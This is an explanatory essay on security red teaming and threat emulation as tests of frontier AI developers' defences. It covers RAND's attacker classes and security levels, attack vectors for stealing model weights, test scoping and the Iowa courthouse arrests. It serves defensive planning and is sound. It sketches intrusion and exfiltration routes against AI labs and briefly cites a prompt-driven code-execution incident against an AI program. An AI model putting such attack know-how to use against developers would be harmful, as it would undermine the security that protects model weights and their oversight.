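# Threat emulation and red teaming as tests of frontier AI developers' security

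## What security red teaming of an AI developer tests

Security red teaming means attacking an organisation, with its permission, to find faults in its defences before a real adversary uses them. Companies that build frontier AI (models that match or exceed the most capable in existence) can use it to test their staff, offices, networks and computing clusters, and the procedures they rely on for safety. The attackers are called the red team, and the defenders who detect and respond to them are called the blue team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and the wider security industry followed.

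### Five kinds of test

In a hypothetical engagement, the head of security at an AI developer puts a worthless text file beside the weights of the company's newest model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. She hires six outsiders and gives them four months to read the file back to her. She, a lawyer and a senior engineer form the control team, which knows about the test and can stop it. Nobody tells the blue team, the staff who defend the company's systems. A written agreement, called the rules of engagement, sets the scope of the test: the systems, people and places the attackers may target and the techniques they may use. It also forbids them to open the weights. In the sixth week, the attackers sign in with a contractor's password. In the ninth week, an analyst notices a login at an odd hour, opens a ticket and then closes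 it. In the thirteenth week, the attackers read the file back to the head of security.

The account of the ninth week is most of what the company paid for. The company learned that a path to the weights exists, and that its own staff saw the intruders and did not stop them. It would have learned different things from other tests.

| Kind of test | Goal | Do the defenders know? | Usual duration | Result |
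|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Find known faults on every machine the scanning software can reach | Yes, they often run it | Hours, repeated often | A list of outdated or badly configured machines |
| Penetration test | Break into a named system, such as the storage that holds the weights | Usually | Days or weeks | Faults that a person managed to exploit, with proof |
| Red team | Reach the marker file by any permitted route | Often not | Weeks or months | A timeline of the attack and of what the defenders noticed |
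| Threat emulation | Reach the file with the methods and resources of one adversary, say a particular criminal group | Often not | Weeks or months | The same timeline, for that adversary |
| Purple teaming | Repeat one technique at a time until the alarms catch it | Yes, they take part | Days or weeks | Better detection |

The durations are customary, and no definition depends on them. The differences in goal are better supported, by the control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the catalogue text reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning and works within limits of time, resources and skills. According to the companion passage reproduced at myctrl.tools, red team exercises also test the organisation's ability to defend itself, and may include approaches by email, by telephone or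 in conversation. Under NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, the team should demonstrate both the impact of attacks and what works for the defenders.

A company can therefore pass a penetration test and be breached by a red team in the same month. The hypothetical attackers got in with a valid password, and a tester who examined only the system storing the model weights might have found no flaws in it.

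### Two practices with one name

In the AI industry, "red teaming" more often means model red teaming, which is trying to elicit harmful or incorrect output from a model, typically by writing prompts. It tests the model's behaviour, and the tester may need only an ordinary account. In 2023, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that some experts thought this work was closer to software stress testing than to red teaming as security specialists knew it.

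Majumdar and colleagues think the shared name "red teaming" does harm. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan, and that in generative AI it has narrowed to a search for flaws in finished models. They distinguish "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the system around it, which would run from the first decision to build the system until its retirement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between AI and cyber red teaming, using an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the stages that open a security engagement, such as agreeing terms beforehand or scanning the target. Companies have good reasons not to publish the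 intrusions they commission, so the work of the two groups may overlap more than these counts of publications suggest.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming absorbed into cybersecurity, which already has rules of engagement, disclosure practices and shared tools. They also report the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes, because the older framework would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers take the easiest path, whether or not the fault counts as an AI problem. Majumdar and colleagues are more sceptical of the cybersecurity model. They complain that security specialists had already turned red teaming into a contest to break things, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

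When testing a whole company, it seems right to include whatever path is easiest for an attacker, even if it runs through the company's own AI model. If the developer's coding assistant revealed a contractor's password in an answer, the head of security would want to know, whether the finding counted as model red teaming or security red teaming. But a developer's statement that it has "red teamed" a model leaves open whether anyone ever tried to get into its network.

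### What an attacker could want

The most obvious target is the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who steals them avoids paying for the data, research and computing needed to reproduce a frontier model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The thief would then need only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

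Attackers may also steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. The theft is useful only if the thief, or a buyer, has the computing power and engineers to apply the insight. But a person can pass on an insight in a few sentences of conversation, whereas frontier weights fill terabytes.

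An attacker may also want to secretly alter a model, its data or its safeguards, which is called an integrity attack. Nothing valuable has to leave the company, so alarms for large outgoing transfers may never go off. Other attackers may want to use a model without its safeguards. They can do this with stolen weights, but they might also do it without stealing anything, through an employee's session on an internal version that lacks the public product's filters.

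A marker file is a good substitute for the weights but a rather poor one for an attacker's other targets. The published lists of attacks also focus mainly on theft. RAND limited its 2024 analysis to the theft, copying and imitation of weights, so it left out the poisoning of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to the theft of insights, but covered integrity only where it affects secrecy.

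### Operational capacity and security levels

The strength of a defence can only be described relative to a particular attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position | Matching security level |
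|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
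| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

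The classes describe operations rather than actors, so a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random. Each class includes the capabilities of those below it. The top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that are the highest priorities of the most capable states. RAND puts disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3, although they have little in common, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

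The six outsiders in the hypothetical engagement fall somewhere between OC2 and OC3 in headcount and time. If they had failed, the company would have learned almost nothing about how it would fare against OC4.

RAND deliberately uses weaker wording towards the top of the scale. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND also lists benchmark protective measures for each level, including red teaming that grows more demanding as the levels rise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five classes of attacker but give insights a separate set of levels, because a company might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

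### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector here is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Real operations chain several together. RAND lists 38 in nine categories, and the last column below sorts them by what the attacker has to reach.

| Category | Vectors | Examples | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Outdated software; zero-days, which are faults the vendor does not yet know of | Machines |
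| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Cracked or exposed passwords; social engineering | Machines, except for social engineering, which needs people |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in login and encryption software | Machines |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A second, less protected copy of the weights | Machines |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Faults in machine-learning software; imitating a model from its answers | Machines |
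| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; signals that leak from equipment | Lines and equipment, sometimes from close by |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices; evading door controls; armed break-in; military takeover | Buildings and the devices in them |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Vendors with access; code from outside | Other companies |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes; extortion; placing a candidate in a job | People |

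Sorted this way, 19 of the 38 vectors involve only machines, six work through people, and seven require someone to enter a building or physically handle a device. The remaining six involve suppliers or lines and equipment. The sorting is rough, and a simple count gives a military takeover the same weight as an outdated web server. Still, it shows that a purely technical test leaves out many of the vectors, and RAND warns that spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another.

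An even smaller share of the vectors for insights need machines alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors in the same nine categories, and by the same sorting only 14 need machines alone. Six of the 44 are new, including shoulder surfing, former employees, and drawing an insight out of someone in conversation. Their participants were most concerned about human intelligence. They also judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, which exploit defenders' lapses and require little skill.

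### Where the scores come from

RAND gives every attack vector a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scores are based on expert judgment, not on test attacks. The researchers interviewed 32 experts: six from government security agencies, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI specialists and two authorities on insider threats. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and debated them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

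RAND usually listed an attack vector because it had been used in a documented real attack, but it included some on expert testimony. The researchers also discarded any claim that an attack was infeasible if known cases contradicted it. The list is therefore better supported than the numbers attached to it.

Each score estimates the chance that one operation of the given class can carry out the technique against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and that doing so brings it closer to the weights. The scores therefore do not give the odds for a developer that has spent heavily on security. RAND still uses them to set its security levels, placing the measure against a given technique at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

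The experts agreed most about digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the capabilities of states. They agreed mainly that the answers for AI-specific techniques were unknown. RAND suspects its assessments are too low, because several of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

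## Building a test around a real adversary

RAND's feasibility scores describe attacks on an average technology company with basic defences. A company's control team can commission a threat emulation to find out how that specific company would fare against a specific attacker. Much of the work comes before anyone touches the company's network.

### From an adversary to an attack plan

The control team first chooses which attacker to imitate. Suppose the head of security in the hypothetical engagement, in which six outsiders reached the marker file in thirteen weeks, now worries about extortion gangs. An operational capacity class alone would give a red team little to copy, because a class such as OC3 covers attackers who would behave quite differently once inside. She therefore picks a real group, Lapsus$, which stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

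A threat intelligence provider, often a different firm from the red team, then writes two studies. One describes what the adversary wants, how it gets in and what it does next. The other describes the company as this adversary would see it from outside, including its exposed login pages, its suppliers and the staff whose jobs are listed online. A provider studying Lapsus$ could start with the press reports that RAND collected. The group got past multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, by sending someone login requests until they approved one. Its breach of Okta, which handles logins for other companies, affected hundreds of Okta's customers. A provider would probably conclude that the group prefers to get in through people and suppliers rather than by exploiting unknown software flaws.

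There is much less evidence about thieves who want model weights. RAND counted one known case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A provider working for an AI developer therefore has to reason from thefts of other things, such as source code, and should mark the passages that do so as inference.

The red team next translates the adversary's habits into techniques. Most teams use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Each technique's entry lists groups known to have used it and suggests ways to detect it. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, does the same for attacks on AI systems. Its case records, which RAND cites, include the December 2022 compromise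 of a component used by PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, and a 2023 incident in which someone made a program called MathGPT run code by typing text into it.

A fragment of the plan for the imitation of Lapsus$ might look like this.

| Tactic | Technique | In this test | What the defenders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Repeated login requests | The team holds a contractor's password and sends requests until he approves one | A burst of refused requests |
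| Initial access | Use of a valid account | The team signs in as the contractor | A new device at an odd hour |
| Collection | Reading internal documents | The team looks up where the company stores its weights | One account opening hundreds of unrelated pages |
| Exfiltration | Upload to an outside web service | The team sends out the marker file | Traffic to an unfamiliar address |

With the plan in this form, the control team can check in advance whether the company has an alarm for each row. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors would be a poor substitute. RAND considered using the structure of ATT&CK and ATLAS but decided against it, because it wanted only the steps that bring a thief directly closer to the weights. An emulation also needs the steps in between, such as looking around, staying hidden and getting back in after a password change. ATT&CK is also limited, because it records techniques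 that somebody has already caught and published.

The red team writes scenarios from the techniques. Each scenario specifies where the attackers start, what they are trying to reach and when they must stop. The objective must be something both sides can check afterwards, such as whether the attackers read the marker file. A second scenario might have the same gang try to change a harmless line in a training configuration, to test for an integrity attack.

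During the attack, the testers keep a timed log and report to the control team, which tells the blue team nothing. Afterwards, the testers and the blue team replay the attack together. They compare the log with the defenders' alerts and tickets, find where an alarm failed to go off or an analyst dismissed it, and repeat the techniques that were missed until detection works. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain faults nobody can patch. For such a fault, the defenders may have to add a new alarm or tighten a restriction instead.

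### Threat-led testing in finance

Financial regulators have made this procedure routine. The unofficial guide *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU* traces it from CBEST, which the Bank of England created in 2013, through the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework of 2018, to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which made it legally binding. The guide describes CBEST as the first regulator-led scheme to require scenarios based on real threat intelligence.

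A CBEST assessment can start in one of three ways, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Regulators may request one as part of regular supervision, a firm may ask for one, or regulators may call for one after an incident to check that the repairs worked. The regulator stays involved alongside the firm's control group and the intelligence provider. A CBEST also differs from an ordinary penetration test in how its target is set. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the testers mimic attackers who want to compromise the firm's important business services, so planning starts with the services the firm must keep running and then moves to the machines that support them.

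CBEST has four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. TIBER-EU and DORA tests have three: preparation, testing and closure. Their testing phase includes both the threat intelligence work and the attack. The EU's technical standards for DORA tests require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks. A shorter test would push the red team to hurry, making it easier to detect than a patient attacker. The closure phase includes a replay of the attack with the defenders.

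All three schemes use live systems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* explains that CBEST testers work on production systems to assess how well an institution detects and responds to attack. It also reports that firms often failed at secure configuration. A laboratory copy of a bank would lack the forgotten accounts, tired analysts and hastily granted security exceptions that intruders rely on. Testing live systems risks real damage, which is one reason the control team must be able to halt the test at any time.

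The control team also keeps the test secret, which can change the order of the work. STAR-FS, a sister scheme to CBEST, includes an optional assessment of how good the firm's own threat intelligence is. This assessment belongs to the intelligence phase, but the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) puts it after the attack, because earlier questions might alert staff outside the control group to the test.

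An AI developer could adopt the phases, the secrecy and the twelve-week minimum largely unchanged, but would have more trouble with the intelligence and the live systems. The intelligence would be thinner, judging by the short list of known leaks. The live systems might include a training run that has already cost tens of millions of dollars, and a control team may well decide that no finding would justify interrupting it.

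### What RAND asks of testing at each level

CBEST bases a test on a firm's important services and likely attackers, while RAND bases it on the security level (SL) a developer wants to claim. RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also does everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Testing that RAND adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year | No number given |
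| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration-tests the system before the company counts it as secure; the company pays outsiders who report faults | No number given |
| SL3 | The security team runs penetration tests continuously; testers try the buildings; an elite outside team with substantial funding attacks with the design, the code and an employee's credentials | Two |
| SL4 | The outside team has a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; testers attack the physical site that holds the weights; people and software try to get data out from inside it | Four |
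| SL5 | A dedicated in-house team searches for unknown flaws that could expose the weights | Eight |

The largest change comes between SL2 and SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the outside team receives an employee's credentials so that it can act as an insider. It can also get any other access or information it requests, if that would let it test another part of the system. RAND wants testers who have found and exploited serious vulnerabilities before, and gives people from Google's Project Zero and Microsoft's Security Response Center as examples.

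SL4 adds a continuous test, which some practitioners call blue-dye testing. The company places a program beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed. Human testers also start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways out that nobody has thought of.

The last column of the table affects how the company designs its tests. RAND defines an independent layer as a defence that the security team believes would hold even if every other layer had failed completely. Testers must examine each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed. To test an inner layer separately, they need access past the outer one even if they have not breached it. From SL3 upwards, the company therefore has to give them that access to carry out RAND's benchmark.

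At SL5, the level with the strongest attackers, RAND adds only one item under red-teaming, a search for flaws that doesn't involve emulating a particular attacker. The benchmarks are also looser than they may appear. RAND says they are neither a standard nor a compliance regime, and it doesn't specify an amount for "substantial" funding. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. At one extreme was the view that the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker, and at the other that no system would be a serious obstacle to OC5.

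A company could therefore hire a middling team, call it elite and claim to have met the benchmark. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, calibrated to particular adversaries, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests to AI developers, and one of them, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. The paper discloses the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for its effects. The gap in the benchmark is clear without the survey, though Irregular stands to gain if it is filled.

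### Imitating OC5 with concessions

Six people working for four months provide two person-years of labour. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for years, and just one year of that is 500 times as much labour. More money might reduce that ratio, but other differences would remain.

States develop attack capabilities long before they choose a target. RAND warns against judging a defence by the market price of breaking it, such as $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser, because a state that already holds such a flaw can use it again at little extra cost. The state also has agents trained years earlier who can apply for sensitive jobs, and it can intercept communications with legal cover. A commercial red team is not allowed to bribe or threaten the client's staff or arrest their relatives, as a state could.

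Finding testers with the right skills is another problem. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden backdoors in models, says that traditional cyber red teams typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may never have learned to operate like a state. It recommends that the US government fund periodic exercises against frontier companies, run by the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. Defenders have a similar shortage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for withstanding OC5, acknowledges that companies may need the government's help to vet their staff well enough.

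A concession gives the red team the result of a capability it lacks. Four concessions could substitute for much of what an OC5 attacker has, though each leaves something untested.

| What an OC5 attacker might have | Concession | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| An employee working for it | A real employee's account and laptop | Whether vetting or colleagues would have exposed the recruit |
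| A software flaw unknown to the vendor | Control of the machine that the flaw would open | Whether using the flaw would have set off an alarm |
| A way into the building | An escorted visit to the machine room | Whether guards and doors would have stopped the intruder |
| Years of study of the target | Design documents and source code | Whether anyone would have noticed the study |

Suppose the same head of security now wants to claim SL4. At that level, RAND's measures include a hardware limit on how much data can leave where the weights are kept. RAND's example is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Her weights take up one terabyte, so the limit is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 4 gigabytes in 30 days if spread evenly. Her first test could not have examined this measure, because a short text file is smaller than almost any limit.

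For the new test, she puts 20 gigabytes of random data, which the testers cannot usefully compress, on a server inside the protected area. An OC5 attacker might reach this server through an undisclosed flaw in the software that manages it. Her testers know of no such flaw and might spend the whole contract looking for one, so she gives them control of the server on the first day and 30 days to get the data out.

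If the red team takes out 9 gigabytes, some route bypasses the limit and her engineers must find it. If the team takes out 3 gigabytes and nobody notices, the limit has held but the monitoring has failed, and a patient attacker could carry on for years. If an analyst isolates the server on the second day, she knows that her staff can catch this team using this server, but not whether they would have noticed the break-in that the team was allowed to skip.

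Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same kind of barrier. Their draft calls for a physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of the protected area, meant to stop the weights from leaving even if other security measures fail. A test of that limit has to begin with the other measures already defeated.

### Whether concessions assume what was to be shown

One of her engineers might complain that she rigged the test. She gave the attackers access to a server next to the weights, they took data from it, and now she reports that the weights are at risk. The engineer would say she should have tested whether an intruder could reach that server.

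She tested whether the output limit would still hold if an attacker controlled this server. The complaint would be right if she reported instead that OC5 can steal the weights. The company claimed that the limit would hold when it counted it as an independent layer, and the concession only creates the condition needed to test that claim. RAND reasons similarly at SL3, telling defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access because they are insiders, hold unknown flaws or have spent longer studying the system than its developers did.

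To assess the overall risk, she also needs evidence from outside the test that a real adversary could obtain what she gave away. For unknown flaws, she can use public records. RAND notes that OpenSSL, software that protects a large share of internet traffic, had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities reported in nine years. Attackers have often held flaws for years before anyone reported them, so RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws at any time.

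For insiders, the only evidence is the experts' scores. The experts put the chance that an OC5 operation succeeds in bribing or persuading someone at above 80 per cent, and gave the same score for planting a candidate in a job. They gave OC3 attackers 60 to 80 per cent for bribery but no more than 20 per cent for planting a candidate. A test that imitates a criminal gang can therefore fairly give the testers an account that a bribed employee might hand over, but giving them the access of a long-planted agent would be too generous. A developer that vets and monitors its staff more carefully than the average company could reasonably argue for lower figures.

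The engineer's complaint gets stronger with each concession a test makes. Suppose a test grants the red team three things, each of which a real adversary would have an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining. The adversary would then have about a 51 per cent chance of reaching the test's starting position. If each chance were 50 per cent, that would fall to about 12 per cent. A theft that succeeds from such a position may be one that hardly any real attacker could carry out. Each concession also removes the risk of discovery that a real attacker would run in taking that step.

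Delaying concessions can limit how much evidence a test loses. In TIBER-EU and DORA tests, the control team may give the red team a "leg-up", the European term for a concession, once the red team can get no further on its own. The failed attempts then remain as evidence about the outer defences. RAND's SL3 team has the design and the code from the start, which saves weeks but loses that evidence. A company with enough time could let the testers work unaided for the first half of the contract, give them the design and code for the second, and report the two halves separately.

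Whenever the concessions are made, a red team's failure doesn't show that a real adversary would fail too. A concession can give testers access but not a method they have never heard of, and the control team can only concede what it has thought of. RAND lists cases in which states used a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered it. If the head of security's team gets nothing past the output limit in 30 days, she can report that the limit held against these six people, starting from that server, but she has no grounds to say it would hold against OC5.

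## Restricted and unrestricted scope

Apart from concessions, which help the red team, most terms in the rules of engagement restrict it. The rules set the scope of the test and the hours the team may work. They also record who authorised the attack, who can stop it and on what grounds, whom the testers should phone out of hours, and how they must handle any data they obtain. Testers who enter buildings carry a signed letter containing the essentials.

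No test is fully unrestricted, because a client cannot authorize its testers to break the law. A realistic broad scope permits every attack that the client can lawfully and safely allow. Gekker and colleagues want specifications for elite red teams to allow something close to this. Their list of tactics includes malware, social engineering, attempts to enter buildings, and human intelligence work, whether real or simulated. They say that companies often restrict which attacks testers may use, and that this can leave a company falsely confident in its security.

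### What clients put off limits

The usual exclusions have sensible reasons behind them, but each leaves a real attacker something to use.

| The client excludes | Usual reason | What an attacker could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Production systems, which customers or training runs depend on | An attack could cause an outage or ruin a run | Faults that exist only on the live system |
| Suppliers | They own their systems and have not agreed to a test | A vendor's standing login |
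| Executives | Their messages hold confidential deals and legal advice | An account whose requests staff rarely question |
| Personal devices | They belong to employees, who would have to consent | A home laptop that opens company email |
| Buildings | A guard may hurt a tester, and a landlord may own the premises | An unlocked door |
| Nights and weekends | The engineers who could repair an accident are at home | The hours when the fewest people are watching |
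| Malicious code | It may spread, or stay behind after the test | Lasting control of a machine |
| Surprise, by warning the defenders | Staff might shut systems down over a false alarm | Everyday inattention |

Telling staff about a test in advance can change how they behave, even though it leaves every attack route open to the testers. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes what operators overlooked in tests of American weapons between 2012 and 2017. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately noisy, and the operators still missed it. On one system, the intrusion alarm correctly registered the attack, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. Operators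 who had been warned would probably have checked the logs that week, making the defences look better than they were.

Limited time also restricts a test. Most of the assessments GAO studied lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its target. Defence officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on a target.

### The cost of an exclusion

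Suppose an attacker can try several independent routes into a company, which succeed with probabilities p1 to pn. The attacker stays out only if every route fails, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn).

An attacker might have a 0.10 probability of getting in through an exposed server, 0.40 by persuading a help desk to reset a password, and 0.25 through a contractor's laptop. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.405, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.595. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any company.

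| Routes in scope | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Server only | 0.10 |
| Server and laptop | 0.325 |
| Server and help desk | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.595 |
| All three, if a warning to the defenders halves each chance | 0.335 |

If a company puts only the server in scope, the testers might find a flaw there. If the engineers then close it completely, a real attacker's chance of getting in falls from 0.595 to 0.55. More often, the testers find nothing. The chance that the server route fails but at least one of the others would have worked is 0.90 × 0.55, or 0.495. So about half the time, the company would get a clean result even though an attacker free to choose any route could have got in.

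The assumption of independence is doubtful. A company that neglects its servers probably neglects its help desk too. If half of all companies are careful, with chances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05, and half are careless, with chances of 0.18, 0.70 and 0.45, the averages are the same as before, but the chance that at least one route works drops to about 0.51 across the two groups. Attempts can also affect each other. A clumsy call to the help desk may alert defenders everywhere, while a stolen laptop may contain details that make the next call more convincing.

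Dependence between the routes matters less for the choice of scope than it may seem. If each route's overall chance of success stays the same, the combined chance lies between 0.40, the chance for the best single route, and 0.75, the sum of all three. Even 0.40 is four times what a test of the server alone would measure.

GAO found at least one case in which testers could not fully assess a weapon because it used its manufacturer's corporate networks, which they had no permission to attack. Other teams had to simulate a weapon's connections to outside systems, and one could not attack through classified networks. GAO accepted that such limits had practical reasons, but still concluded that the Defense Department probably knew about only a small share of the faults that existed. Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had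 never had a cybersecurity assessment.

### The case for limits

Live systems can break under very mild attacks. GAO describes weapons that partly shut down when testers scanned them, and a team that had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

Testers can also intrude on people who never agreed to a test. A tester who opens an engineer's mailbox reads messages from everyone who wrote to her, and one who reaches a chatbot's records may read customers' conversations. A supplier's server may hold other firms' data. The client cannot waive these third parties' rights. In many countries, entering a computer system without its owner's permission is a crime, so testers could be prosecuted for attacking a system the client did not own, even if the client authorised the attack.

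A narrow scope can also produce better evidence about the systems inside it. Officials told GAO that testers with little time look for the easiest way in and do not try to find every fault. In the worked example, they would probably begin with the help desk. If they got in that way during the first week, they might never look closely at the server, and the company would learn almost nothing about it. The probabilities in the formula also depend on effort, so a team that divides its weeks among three routes may have a lower chance of success on each than a team that concentrates on one. RAND demands that testers examine each protective layer separately, which in effect means running several narrow tests.

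Some clients restrict a test because they fear it will disrupt their other work. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote in *FY15 Cybersecurity* that officers running large military exercises seldom permitted the full range of attacks, for fear of missing their other training objectives. DOT&E replied that commanders should expect cyberattacks during every critical mission. It was more critical by fiscal 2021, when its *Cyber Assessment Program* blamed the same reluctance for "a false sense of confidence" among troops and leaders. It also listed unrealistic rules of engagement among the most frequent gaps in DOT&E's ability to imitate advanced attackers. An AI developer close to a release could make the officers' argument, and DOT&E's reply would apply there too, because thieves have no reason to hold off during a release.

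### What unclear authority cost in Iowa

A client can agree to a broad scope and still lack the authority to grant it. In 2019, the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired the security firm Coalfire to test their buildings and computer systems. Two of its employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse after midnight on 11 September. They say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that they found a door unlocked, closed it, got past it and set off the alarm. They stayed to see who would come. Six officers arrived, checked their authorisation and told them they could go.

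Then the sheriff arrived and had them arrested. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the two men went to jail on burglary charges, with bail at $100,000, and that prosecutors dropped the charges on 30 January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and their lawyer announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the defendants had agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay $600,000.

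The contract had left several matters open, as state senators heard three weeks after the arrests. Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises the hearing:

- **The building.** The courthouse also housed county offices that had nothing to do with the courts, and the sheriff's office was responsible for its security. Court officials had told Coalfire during an earlier contract, in 2015, that they did not control the courthouses. They may not have repeated this in 2019.
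- **The hours.** Under the contract, the courts had to approve any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Court officials knew of no request for approval. De Mercurio and Wynn say that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours.
- **The methods.** The contract allowed the testers to pick locks. Court officials had expected them to use lockpicks only on secured areas under the courts' own control.
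- **The drafting.** Coalfire wrote the contract, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it.

Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the court officials found the contract language ambiguous and saw no sign of deception on either side. The firm thought the state probably had authority over security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but could not say whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. De Mercurio and Wynn see the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. But a settlement doesn't decide that question, and the law firm's doubt about the shared parts of the building is hard to dismiss.

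The sheriff was not told about the test beforehand. Diaz says the testers were supposed to keep it from law enforcement so that the results would be valid, which is a normal reason for secrecy. But the Polk County sheriff, whose courthouse the testers had also entered, and a state patrol officer both told the senators that officers responding to an unexplained alarm could have created a risk of harm. The control team could have reduced the danger by telling one senior officer in each agency, who could have kept the secret until an alarm went off. The team would also have learned of the sheriff's objection before the test began.

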